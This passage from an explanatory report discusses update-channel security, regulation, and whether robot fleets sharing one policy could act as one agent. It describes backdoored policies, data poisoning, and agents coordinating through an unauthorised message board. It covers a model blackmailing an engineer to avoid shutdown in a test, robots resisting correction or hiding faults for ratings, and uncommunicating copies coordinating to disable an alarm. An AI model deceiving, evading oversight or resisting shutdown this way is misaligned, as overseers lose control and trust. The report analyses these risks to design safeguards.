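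### The update-channel dilemma

DJI's customers didn't have to do anything to get the repair. The central system that exposed their homes also let the company close the gap in all of them at once. The general problem can be set out in steps:

1. A fleet's policy will have some dangerous faults that tests before release don't find.
2. Some of these faults can hurt people before most owners get round to installing a repair.
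3. So somebody needs the power to change every robot quickly, without asking each owner.
4. A robot can check who sent an update, but it can't judge what the sender intends.
5. So whoever holds the update channel can also redirect every robot quickly.

Waymo's trouble with school buses supports the first step, and the second is hard to deny for any machine heavy enough to injure a child. The third is too broad, because in an emergency a company usually needs to stop robots from doing something, as when Waymo kept its cars off roads that might flood. It seldom needs to teach them a new way of moving that same day. It could build a fast channel that can only add restrictions and a slower one, with staged release and outside checks, for new policies.

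Someone who took over the fast channel couldn't make a robot attack anyone, but could order every care robot to stay still. This is less dangerous than full control, but still serious for patients.

A controller that ignores remote updates weakens the fifth step, because it limits what a hostile policy can do. However, the company can't repair it remotely either, so if one of the controller's rules turned out to be dangerous, a technician would have to visit every home.

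### Five ways to divide control

**Signed updates** are the most basic protection. The maker adds a digital signature that only its secret key can produce, and the robot rejects any update whose signature doesn't match. Without a reliable check, a stranger can send the robot altered software. In February 2026, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, warned that Unitree robots could accept altered updates as genuine, and that the problem appeared to affect all the company's current products.

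A signature proves where an update came from, so it doesn't help if the maker is malicious, obeys a bad order or loses its key. Requiring signatures can also lock out the owner. If a robot accepts only its maker's software, a volunteer can't repair it after the maker closes. Owners of the Moxie robot needed an official update before they could use the replacement server.

**Split authority** makes it harder to misuse the key. A robot might accept a new policy only with two signatures out of three, from the maker, a testing laboratory and a body that represents owners. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key, and each signer has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

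| Signatures needed | Attacker gets enough keys | Emergency update gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three signatures works better than a single key on both counts. But the figures mean little if one government can give orders to all three signers, or if the laboratory depends on the maker for its income. The signers also can't tell what a neural network will do from its parameters, so they would be approving test results, and a model with a backdoor can pass the tests.

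**A physical stop button** lets a bystander stop the robot without an account or an app. The button should cut power to the motors without relying on software, because a hacker could disable a stop that works through the robot's computer. Laflamme warns that someone who controlled a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds, could switch off its collision detection. But a legged robot may fall on someone when its motors lose power, and a burglar or a child could also press the button. The button also doesn't protect people from a hacker who is secretly watching their homes through the robot.

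**Local operation** lets a robot do its daily work without the maker's servers. NEO already makes its safety-critical decisions on board, according to 1X (2026). A robot that works entirely offline would keep working if its maker closed, and an intruder in a distant server couldn't reach it. But it would also miss urgent repairs and contribute nothing to the shared policy. Being offline doesn't fully protect a robot, because the attacks on Unitree robots came over Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to switch Bluetooth off and keep the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network.

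**Public audit** makes misuse easier to discover. Each update has a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If robots accept only updates whose fingerprints appear in a public list, the maker can't secretly send a special version to one household. Auditors could ask why an unexpected entry had appeared. This makes updates somewhat slower and less secret, and auditors may find a bad update only after the robots have installed it. It also depends on companies listening to people who find faults, which Unitree did much better in 2026 than in 2025.

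### One owner, many robots

One argument against a single company owning a very large fleet is that the company with the most robots collects the most data, so its robots improve faster and sell better, which brings in more data. Eventually that company might run most of the robots in homes, warehouses and hospitals.

Control of the update channel would give the company an unusual kind of power. Someone who orders thousands of people to do something illegal depends on their cooperation, and some of them will refuse or call a journalist. Robots do what their policy makes them do, so a few people with control of the channel could direct a workforce that can't refuse or resign. A government could take over the company to gain the same power.

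The first link is uncertain. In AgiBot's phone-packaging experiment, the gains shrank as the fleet grew. If the gains stop early, a rival with a small fleet can keep up. But homes vary much more than test benches, so a general household robot may benefit from a larger fleet for longer.

The humanoid market is still divided between companies. Reuters, citing Counterpoint Research, gives Unitree just under a fifth of global sales. The market is much more concentrated by country. Chinese-made humanoids accounted for nearly 90% of those sold in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. A government could in principle put pressure on several competing companies at once. Competitors may also depend on the same suppliers. Unitree and 1X both depend on Nvidia for chips, although selling a chip doesn't by itself give Nvidia control of a robot.

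Competition authorities can also block mergers or break up a dominant company, and courts can punish a maker that misuses its robots. These remedies take months or years, while *SOP*'s learner could deliver a new policy in seconds. They deter a company that expects to answer to a court, but they don't physically prevent it from sending the update.

Present robots are also limited. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, quotes Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of iRobot, who argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much companies spend on training them. AgiBot's robots have since folded shirts well under supervision, which counts against the strongest reading of that claim. But they need the shirt laid out within reach, and a robot with that limitation would make a poor soldier or police officer. There are also still few robots,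 although 1X plans for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

This is a good answer to the fear of a robot army in the near future, but a weaker answer to the fear of surveillance, because a robot needs no dexterity to film a room. The Romo can't pick up a cup, yet it gave a stranger a view into thousands of homes. Even if robots are weak, their owner has power over people who depend on them, because the owner can threaten to switch them off.

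### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers connected products and the remote computing they depend on, so it applies to a home robot and its maker's servers. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and to give a first warning within 24 hours. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

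From then on, makers will have to provide security updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, normally at least five years. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off. Makers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, though this may be hard for a trained policy.

The act would have helped only partly in the cases above. The duty to report applies only when a flaw is being actively exploited, and DJI says it found no misuse. A maker that is closing has to warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users. It doesn't have to keep its servers running, so a company like Embodied could still leave families with robots that no longer talk.

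The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and to fit most machines with an emergency stop. A machine that keeps learning must stay within its defined task and range of movement. These rules suit robots in factories and warehouses, but it is less clear whether they apply to a humanoid such as NEO, because the regulation excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment.

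### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models of these devices can't get the approval they need for sale in the United States. According to the FCC's fact sheet, the security determination behind the decision warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to spy on Americans.

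According to Ars Technica (2026), the measure covers networked robots that move on the ground and weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including most new robot vacuums. It applies to robots from Japan and Germany as well as China, but exempts fixed industrial arms, medical robots and robotaxis. Owners can keep the robots they have, and shops can still sell models that the FCC had already approved, though Reuters notes that the agency can withdraw those approvals. Makers of new models can apply for an exemption.

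Under the FCC's own rules, the listing would have stopped makers from changing the software of robots already in use, even to repair a security flaw. The FCC waived that rule in a separate notice. The waiver will last until at least 1 January 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The agency had already extended similar waivers for drones and routers in May, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. American officials thus consider foreign control of new robots too dangerous to allow, but preventing makers from repairing old ones would also be dangerous.

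The ban depends on where a robot is built rather than how secure it is, so an American robot with the same flaw as the Romo could still go on sale. The ban may also reduce competition. To count as American, a model must be assembled in the United States and get at least 65% of its component value from there, rising to 75% by 2029, according to Digital Trends. Founders of American robot companies told reporters that this threshold is nearly impossible to meet now, while Agility Robotics welcomed the protection from cheaper Chinese rivals. If few companies can meet the threshold, American households will depend less on foreign makers and more on a few domestic ones.

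## Whether robots with one policy make one agent

Whoever controls the update channel can direct a whole fleet. Some people fear instead that thousands of robots with one policy will begin to act as a single agent with its own aims, without anyone directing them. This is usually called a "hive mind", a phrase that mixes up several things a group of robots might share.

### What "hive mind" can mean

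| Part | What it means | An example without the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared skills | The robots can do the same things | Two rival shops buy the same cleaning robot and keep it offline |
| Shared memory | One robot can use what another recorded | Robots of different makes look up the same hospital map for different jobs |
| Shared goals | The robots work towards the same outcome | Two rescue teams' robots search for the same missing child, out of radio contact |
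| Live communication | The robots exchange messages as they work | Cars of different makes signal that they are braking, each on its own way home |
| Joint decision | One procedure turns many inputs into a choice for the whole group | Shareholders who have never met post their votes on a merger |

Joint decision can't do without communication altogether, because the votes have to reach whoever counts them. It can do without a live exchange, though.

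The fleets of 2026 share skills, but they share memory only in a limited sense, because the cloud learner reads the pooled recordings and the robots don't. A robot stuck on a T-shirt can't look up how another robot got unstuck, so it has to wait for a new policy.

Their goals come from people. In *SOP*, one policy did three kinds of job, and the researchers chose which robot did which. *Learning from Fleet Experience* states the aim of its training as a formula:

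J(θ) = E[ y(τ) ]

Here τ is one robot's attempt at a task, and y is 1 if the operator marks the attempt as a success and 0 if not. Training aims to raise the average of y. The formula doesn't reward helping another robot, or anything the fleet might achieve as a group. *SOP* likewise treats each robot as having a separate decision problem in its own surroundings. Its method doesn't teach robots to work with one another, although the paper opens with a line praising collaboration, which it credits to Darwin.

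The robots also don't communicate with each other live, although some of the programs' names suggest they do. The 96 robots that packed phones sent their camera images to a data centre through a program called SwarmLink, which pools the robots' requests so that the computers can process them efficiently. Another program, HotSwarm, restarted a robot's software after a fault. The robots share processors, but the policy works out each robot's movements from that robot's own images, joint positions and instruction.

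The closest thing to a joint decision is training, which turns everyone's records into one set of parameters. Training changes how every robot will behave in a given situation, but it doesn't determine what the fleet does at a particular time.

### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has made the best-known case that copies of one model can learn in a way that people can't. He argues in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) that digital computers keep the program separate from the machine, so the same model can run on many machines and survive the loss of any of them. A computer that worked more like a brain would learn to use the quirks of its own hardware, and what it had learned would be lost when that hardware failed. It could pass on its knowledge only by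 having a newer machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

Digital copies have a faster way to share what they learn. Thousands of them can study different data, work out how their own weights (the parameters θ) should change, and then average the changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

He later made the same argument with larger numbers. The abstract of his 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, calls digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. He made a similar claim in a lecture excerpted in the University of Manitoba's *Are we designing AI to serve us—or replace us?* (2026). In a 2026 podcast interview, quoted by CEO Interviews, he explained such numbers by saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange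 on the order of a trillion bits when they average their weights. He called the averaging "very democratic".

For comparison, if a spoken sentence carries 100 bits, a trillion bits would take 10 billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of nonstop talking at one sentence every five seconds. But the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. "That handle is hot" takes a second to say and can save a listener from a burn, while a robot may need many recorded attempts to learn to avoid the handle. Language can also reach many people at once, as when a million people read the same book.

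The averaging, which federated learning also uses, is sound if the copies start from the same θ and each computes its gradient on an equal amount of data. The average of the gradients is then the gradient of the average error, so averaging gives exactly the step that a single learner would take with all the data. In this sense, each copy benefits from the others' experience.

The equality holds for one step. If the copies train separately for a long time before they average, the result can be worse than any of them. Suppose one weight w determines which way a robot steers around a chair, and the error is (w² − 1)². Two copies reach an error of 0, one by learning w = 1 and passing on the right, the other by learning w = −1 and passing on the left. Their average is w = 0, which has an error of 1 and steers the robot into the chair.

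A Korean opinion piece, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, makes the related objection that training on one server's data may lower a weight that training on another's would raise. It also criticises Hinton's comparison of the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know what any one of them has learned. It argues that the language models behind chatbots mostly learn before release and don't change their weights while they talk to users, and that people run the process of saving and distributing new weights.

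The timing objection is weaker for robot fleets, since *SOP* could deliver a new policy within seconds. But "automatically" is still wrong for them, because what AgiBot's policies learned from a single robot didn't always work on others of the same model. In both *SOP* and *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots upload recordings and one learner does the training, so the robots don't average anything. The four door-opening arms of 2016, which trained on their own recordings and sent in updates, were closer to Hinton's description.

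Hinton's argument is about knowledge and doesn't imply that the copies share a will. In the podcast, he describes each copy as deciding for itself how it would like to change. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* reports that he also said in that interview that AI models are already conscious, but the case for weight sharing doesn't depend on that claim. His fear that people will lose control of AI is based on how intelligent it could become. In the 2023 abstract, he expects digital systems to become much more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, and thinks it unlikely that anyone could stop a superintelligence that wanted to take over.

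### When a group is an agent

Philosophers have long argued about whether a company or a court can be an agent in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), say that an agent must represent how things are, have aims, and be able to act on both. A group can meet that standard if its members are organised so that the group's judgements are consistent. An invented case with three warehouse robots shows why this is harder than it sounds. The robots have agreed to close an aisle if it has a spill and people are coming, and they vote on each point.

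| | Is there a spill? | Are people coming? | Close the aisle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot B | Yes | No | No |
| Robot C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each robot's are consistent. The group holds, by two votes to one, that there is a spill and that people are coming, yet it leaves the aisle open. If it instead voted only on the two facts and then applied the rule, it would close an aisle that two of its three members would have left open. List and Pettit take cases like this as a reason to treat a well-organised group as an agent whose judgements aren't simply those of most of its members.

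A fleet with one policy has no such procedure. If one robot is setting the table and another in the same house has been told to clear it, they could keep undoing each other's work, because the shared parameters include no mechanism to detect the conflict.

The company that runs the fleet does have procedures, with managers who set aims, engineers who compare reports and a channel through which it acts. On List and Pettit's account, the company could well be an agent, with the robots as its tools. That is a reason to worry about the company, or about anyone who seizes its fleet. To form an agent of their own, the robots would need some way to reach common judgements and act on them without the company.

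### From shared learning to loss of control

The fear that they might do so can be written as an argument:

1. Many robots run one policy.
2. Robots with one policy make similar choices in similar situations.
3. They can coordinate.
4. They pursue a goal that people did not intend.
5. They have enough physical reach to resist correction.
6. So people can lose control of the whole fleet at once.

The conclusion requires every premise to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who accepts the first premise and gives each of the next four an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold would give the conclusion a 41% chance. Someone who gives each of those four a 30% chance would give it less than 1%. Two people can both consider every premise "possible" and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

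The first premise is already true on a small scale, and companies have a commercial reason to make it true on a large one. It needs some qualification, because robots in a fleet may run different versions while training continues, and AgiBot's phone packers and clothes folders had separate policies. A maker that adapted its robots to each household would weaken the premise further. Counting the robots that run each version would show whether it holds in future, and a regulator could require companies to report those numbers.

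Robots with one policy make similar choices almost by definition, because the same function with the same input gives the same probabilities for each action. Waymo's cars have shown how one fault can appear across a fleet. But two robots never get quite the same input. OhmyNews' point that copies don't compute identically also applies to robots, because different hardware rounds numbers differently and many models choose partly at random. A tiny difference in the first second of a grasp can lead to a different position a few seconds later. In AgiBot's tests, robots with the same policy also differed in skill.

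Loss of control would depend on rare choices, so average success rates don't settle whether robots with one policy act as one agent. A better test would put many copies into matched situations they had never met in training, such as a person reaching for the off switch while the robot is halfway through a job. If nearly all of them moved away from the hand, the premise that they act as one would hold where it matters most. If only a few did, the fault would still be dangerous, but the fleet wouldn't be acting as one.

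Coordination requires more than similarity, because robots may have to divide up work, wait for one another or change a plan. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August 2026 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported on many language-model agents that had coordinated during a test through a message board nobody had authorised. Those agents could read and write messages, but a policy that turns camera images into joint movements has no obvious way to compose one. The test also provides no evidence about carrying out a plan with physical bodies. Still, it makes it unwise to assume that agents won't coordinate just because their developers never asked them to. Household robots that pair such a policy with a language model and a network connection would be much closer to the agents in the METR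 report.

Robots with the same policy might be able to cooperate even without exchanging messages. In his 1979 article "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", David Lewis considers two prisoners who think alike. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. If each is nearly sure that the other will reason the same way, staying silent is strong evidence that the other is staying silent too. Lewis thought each should betray anyway, because one prisoner's choice doesn't cause the other's. Other philosophers think the evidence is reason enough to stay silent.

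Copies of one policy are about as close to Lewis's prisoners as anything in the real world. Engineers don't have to settle who is right, but they would want to know which way a trained system reasons. A system that treated its own choice as evidence of what its copies were doing could cooperate with them without communicating. To test for this, researchers could give copies a task in which they gain by acting together, block all communication between them, and compare the results with those of equally skilled robots that run different policies. They could then restore communication, record all of it, and look for cooperation nobody asked for.

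Hinton argues for the premise about unintended goals in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He says an agent must be able to set itself subgoals, such as getting to an airport in order to travel from Switzerland to North America. Gaining power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so he expects capable agents to arrive at both subgoals on their own. His example is a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, though this happened in a fictional scenario that testers had written.

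His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, raised the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that developers would have to design bad intentions into such systems. The subgoal argument is a fair answer because it starts from harmless aims, but it assumes an agent that plans well ahead. The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* predicts only a short run of movements from its instruction and what the robot senses at that moment, so it has little ability to work out that power would be useful. A policy can still learn the wrong thing, such as hiding the dirty pan to get a good rating, without any larger aim.

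A robot's response to an obstacle can show whether it has a bad habit or a goal. If the cupboard where it hides the pan is locked and it stands there pulling at the door, it probably has a habit. The case for a goal is much stronger if it tries the oven, then the rubbish bin, and then asks its owner to leave the room, particularly if it had never practised any of these in training.

Even if every copy learns a goal described in the same words, the copies may not aim at the same outcome. If each robot has learned to keep itself charged, two robots with only one free charger are rivals, because each is trying to charge a different robot. For the fleet to act as one agent, the copies would have to aim at the same state of the world, such as keeping all of the robots running.

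The remaining factor is what the robots can physically do. In *SOP*, robots running its policies folded laundry and assembled boxes continuously for more than 36 hours without getting worse. A robot could also resist correction without overpowering anyone, by holding a door shut or by stopping work in a home where somebody depends on it.

At present, robots also depend on people. People reset the scene between attempts on AgiBot's test benches, and robots break down and need charging. If a robot runs for four hours on a battery, cutting the power to the chargers stops the whole fleet within about four hours, unless the robots can prevent it. Companies could test this premise with drills in which they switch off the network without warning and time how long people take to stop every robot by hand. They could also record how long a fleet keeps working when nobody repairs or recharges it.

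### A thousand copies that cannot communicate

In a hypothetical case, a thousand robots in a thousand houses have the same policy. They have no radios and no cloud connection, but they have all acquired the same unintended goal.

Robots that share a policy can still act at the same moment if the policy ties an action to something they can all observe, such as a clock. Suppose each of a thousand robots independently has a 99% chance of stopping work at midnight. All of them will stop only about once in 23,000 nights, but about 990 will stop on a typical night, which is enough to cause a crisis.

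They are much worse at dividing up work. Suppose the plan needs exactly one robot to go and disable an alarm while the others carry on as normal, so that nobody gets suspicious. If every robot sees the same thing and the policy leaves nothing to chance, either all of them go or none does. If each robot goes with probability p, the chance that exactly one goes is:

P = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1)

With N = 1,000, the best choice is p = 0.001, with which the plan works 37% of the time. Nobody goes in another 37% of cases, and two or more robots go in the remaining 26%. The copies could do better by using a difference in their surroundings. For example, only the robot nearest the alarm could act, if each robot knows its position relative to the others. But they can't revise the plan. When people start switching robots off in one street, the robots in the next street don't find out.

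The robots' similarity also helps the people who repair them. An engineer who finds the cause of a fault in one robot has found it in all thousand, and can predict what the others will do at midnight. Without an update channel, the repair would take a long time, but the engineers would know what to fix.

### A thousand different robots that can

If each robot had a different policy from a different maker, but they could all exchange messages, the alarm would no longer be a problem. The robots would compare serial numbers, and the one with the lowest number would go. If people switched that robot off, the one with the next-lowest number would take over.

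These robots have no reason to act together. Each was trained for its own owner's chores, so they might use their radios only to avoid collisions in the hallway. If each of the thousand designs had an independent 1% chance of containing a dangerous goal, about ten robots would have one, and those goals might conflict. A thousand copies of a single design would also include ten dangerous robots on average, but there would be a 1% chance that all thousand were dangerous and a 99% chance that none were.

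Ten robots could be enough to carry out a plan if the other 990 believe what they are told. A robot that follows spoken or written instructions might block a door because a message said the room behind it was on fire. The 990 would be taking part in the plan without sharing its goal, as people sometimes do. Robots can guard against this by checking who sent a message, though a message with a valid signature can still be false. Differences in design also help, because some robots may ignore the message or report it to their owners.

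By List and Pettit's standard, robots that have different policies but talk to each other could come closer to being one agent than robots that share a policy but don't communicate. The robots that talk can compare what they have seen and settle on a plan, and the plan can survive the loss of a member. A shared policy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collective agency. But it can give every robot the same unintended goal at once, while robots with different policies would have to spread that goal by persuasion or deceit.

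Real fleets may not stay at either extreme for long. Two household robots carrying a sofa downstairs have to signal each other when to lift, and a maker would find it easiest to build this signalling for two copies of its own model. The radio link they use would then connect robots with identical policies, so its designers would have to decide what other data it can send.

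## Shared robot minds in fiction and public debate

Novelists and film-makers imagined robots that shared one mind long before any company built a robot fleet. Most of their stories are about machines that take orders from one centre, and far fewer are about machines that learn from pooled experience. Pooled learning can go wrong in different ways from central control.

| Work | What the machines share | Who controls them | What goes wrong |
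|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | One brain and everything the robots notice | A rule that nobody can change | The robots forbid people anything risky |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Economic data and one another's answers | Officials on paper, the Machines in practice | The Machines secretly push their opponents aside |
| *Star Trek*'s Borg (from 1989) | Thoughts, memories and defences | The collective, and later a queen | They absorb other people by force |
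| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Nothing, once a robot is out alone | Whoever programmed the robot | Its maker has switched off its learning |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (from 2003) | Memories, which pass to a new body at death | Votes among the models | They nearly wipe out humanity |
| *I, Robot* (2004 film) | Orders, over a network link | A central computer | Household robots put cities under curfew |
| *Robopocalypse* (2011) | Orders | An AI called Archos | Everyday machines attack people |
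| *Her* (2013) | Ideas, in talks with one another | The programs themselves | They outgrow their users and leave |

### The salesman's business cards

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" first appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947. In the story, a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all of the sleek black robots called humanoids and uses them as its senses and limbs. Underhill, who sells household androids, visits a new shop run by humanoids. The next morning, a humanoid he has never met greets him by name at his office. It tells him, "We are all one, really," and explains that the humanoids read the business cards in his case the day before.

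Williamson's humanoids don't need a shared learning loop, because no robot has a policy of its own to update. Whatever one unit sees reaches the brain on Wing IV at once. Wing IV is 109 light-years away, and a question and answer by radio would take 218 years, so Williamson had to invent a force that travels infinitely fast.

When the humanoids read his cards, Underhill is a bystander who has bought nothing and agreed to nothing. Later they offer him a free trial at home, then ask him to sign over all his property in exchange for their service. He refuses, but by evening one of his salesmen has quit, his bank has turned down a new loan, and a humanoid is opening his own kitchen door for him. He can still refuse to sign, but he may lose his living if he does, so his choice is hardly free.

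The humanoids follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they take the last part so literally that they forbid almost anything risky. They operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a war destroyed his planet, and he made sure nobody could misuse them, which also prevents him from correcting them. Someone who designs a robot controller that ignores remote updates faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

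Sledge tries to destroy the brain on Wing IV and fails. The humanoids then operate on him, and he comes back content, with no memory of his former life. A company that judged its robots only by asking people whether they were happy would count that operation as a success.

Nobody in the story hacks the humanoids or gives them a cruel order. By 1947, Isaac Asimov's stories in the same magazine had gotten readers used to robots with built-in safety laws. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* argues that Williamson took a different view of those helpful robots instead of returning to the hostile ones of older fiction. Williamson later traced part of the story's feeling to his early childhood on a remote ranch, where his mother kept him in a crib for too long to protect him.

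The sequel, Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949), deals more with surveillance. In one scene, a president's trusted military aide removes his disguise and turns out to be a humanoid. The humanoid calls the aide "a useful fiction" that let the robots watch a weapons crisis develop. The robots' agents had been preparing for ten years before the robots offered their services, and the robots now want authority to monitor all communications.

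The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* describes the novel as more hopeful than the original story. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that he had meant the ending to be tragic, told by people the robots had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He recalled that about 50 newspapers reviewed the novel and that no two reviewers read it the same way.

### Machines that expect disobedience

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052. Four computers called the Machines each run the economy of one region of the world. Small faults have begun to appear, such as 20,000 tons of surplus steel and a canal that is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin for help.

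Calvin points out that a fault in one Machine would show up in all four, because each treats the others' results as correct data. The Machines can therefore fail together even though they don't share a policy. A company that divides its fleet into groups with separate policies could have the same problem if each group trained on the others' results.

Byerley then wonders about false data. Hiram Mackenzie, an official, assures him that a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Fooling it would take a set of false data that was consistent and only subtly wrong, which he thinks is almost impossible. Data poisoning against robots has since worked much as Mackenzie described.

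Technology has also overtaken Mackenzie's example of what the Machines can't do. Cotton buyers pull out a tuft, feel it, listen to it and sort it into one of about a dozen classes. They can't explain how they do this, so nobody knows what data to give the Machines. Robots that learn from demonstrations avoid part of the problem, because a policy can imitate a movement that the demonstrator can't put into words. The robot would still need sensors that pick up what the buyer feels.

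Another official, Lincoln Ngoma, recalls a labour shortage in Mexico caused by a lack of women nearby. He jokes that nobody had thought to give the Machine "sexual data". The case for recording people at home is similar. A system that knows nothing about people's private lives will make mistakes about them, and the remedy is to collect more intimate data.

Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, is ignoring their advice on purpose. Calvin replies that this wouldn't work, because every act of disobedience becomes data for the next answer. If an executive always cuts the recommended amount by a share d, and the right amount is x, the Machine can recommend:

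a = x / (1 − d)

Suppose the right amount of steel is 100,000 tons and the executive always orders 20% less than he is told. The Machine recommends 125,000 tons to allow for this. He cuts the figure by 20%, thinking he is resisting the Machine, and the mill produces the right amount.

Here, a machine learns from how people treat it, but it does so to steer them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, and it also learned to steer its users, though it had no plan for humanity.

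Calvin concludes that the faults are deliberate. The Machines have decided that humanity would suffer without them, so they are quietly removing the people who threaten them. A factory owner has lost his plant, for example, and an engineer has resigned after a cave-in at the canal. The engineer insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time. A tamper-proof log of its answers could have shown whether he was right.

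Byerley is horrified, while Calvin is rather pleased. He objects that she is guessing, and she admits it. Her theory is hard to test because she can explain any mistake as part of the plan, and nobody can inspect the Machines. Each was developed in ten steps, with one artificial brain helping to design a more complicated one at each step. When Byerley asks a Machine about the surplus steel, it answers only that "the matter admits of no explanation".

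### An uplink and a learning switch

The film *I, Robot* began as an unrelated murder mystery and later took its title, some of its characters and the laws of robotics from Asimov's book. It is set in Chicago in 2035, where a company's newest household robots, the NS-5s, have a permanent network link to a central computer called VIKI. VIKI decides that people will destroy themselves if nobody stops them, and uses the link to make the robots impose a curfew. According to a user-written answer on IMDb, VIKI breaks the laws and the robots simply do what it commands.

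When the heroes destroy VIKI, the central computer, the NS-5s immediately go back to normal because the fault was in VIKI's commands. If VIKI had instead trained a dangerous policy and sent it to every robot, destroying VIKI wouldn't have changed the robots' behaviour. Each one would have kept running the policy, and the company would have lost its quickest way to repair them.

Sonny, the film's one NS-5 without the link, can help the heroes because VIKI can't command it. That is a fair argument for robots that can work locally, but working locally wouldn't protect a robot whose policy was already bad when it left the factory.

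*Terminator 2* is unusual because it treats a robot's ability to learn as something good. In a future war, a computer network called Skynet builds robots to kill people. The human resistance captures one, reprograms it and sends it back in time to protect a boy, John Connor. The robot tells him that it learns more the longer it spends with people. In the extended version, it also says that Skynet sets its robots to "read-only" when it sends them out alone. John and his mother, Sarah, take the chip out of the robot's head to change the setting, but Sarah nearly smashes the chip with a hammer.

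A robot in a modern fleet often works in something like the read-only mode, because its parameters don't change during a job. Skynet prevents learning to keep its robots obedient, but a company doesn't need to, since it can do the learning on its own computers and decide what to send back to the robots.

After the change, the Terminator picks up slang from John and begins to understand why people cry. It learns from very few people and passes none of this on to other robots, so it does not meet the test for shared learning. At the end, Sarah lowers it into molten steel at its request, and what it has learned is lost. Hinton's argument about digital copies concerns the opposite case, where what a model has learned survives the machine it runs on.

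### Closer to pooled learning

Of these examples, the Borg are the closest to a robot fleet. They are part human and part machine, and they share their thoughts. A weapon that kills one or two of them soon stops working on the rest, because the whole collective learns from the failure and adapts. This takes seconds and never seems to make any of them worse, whereas AgiBot's smaller fleets did get worse on some jobs. The 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact* then gave the Borg a queen, which made them look more like another case of central command.

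In *Battlestar Galactica*, the enemy Cylons can send their memories to a new body when they die. One of their fighter craft, nicknamed Scar, becomes more dangerous with each death because it remembers how it lost. Each human-looking model has many copies, but copies of the same model fall in love with different people and take different sides.

The series also has a good example of common-cause failure among the humans. Much of their fleet uses the same navigation program. A Cylon agent has planted a backdoor in it, so the ships shut down together when the attack begins. The old warship *Galactica* survives because its commander has refused to network its computers.

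In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse*, an AI called Archos takes central command of the robots and other machines that people rely on. The survivors later find a black cube that holds a history of the war.

*Her* deals most directly with learning from somebody's private life, although it has no robots. Theodore, a lonely man, installs an operating system called Samantha, which reads his e-mails and develops through their conversations. He later finds out that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. The film is about his jealousy, and no character asks whether what Samantha learned from his e-mails affects what it tells the others.

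None of these stories follows a family's recording into a training set and shows how it changes a stranger's robot. That would be difficult to dramatise, partly because there is no villain. For example, after a glass breaks in one kitchen, a robot in another city might, weeks later, hold glasses slightly lower, and its owner would never learn whose glass had broken.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found a similar gap in a wider survey. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they sorted the themes of about 300 works, fiction and non-fiction, into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

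| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence: people become unnecessary |
| Gratification: machines as ideal companions | Alienation: people no longer want one another |
| Dominance: power over enemies | Uprising: machines turn that power on people |

Underhill's story moves from ease to obsolescence, and Theodore's from gratification to alienation. None of the four fears is mainly about who keeps recordings of people's homes. The scheme covers hopes and fears that recur across many works, so it could miss a rarer story about that concern.

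### What robot makers promise

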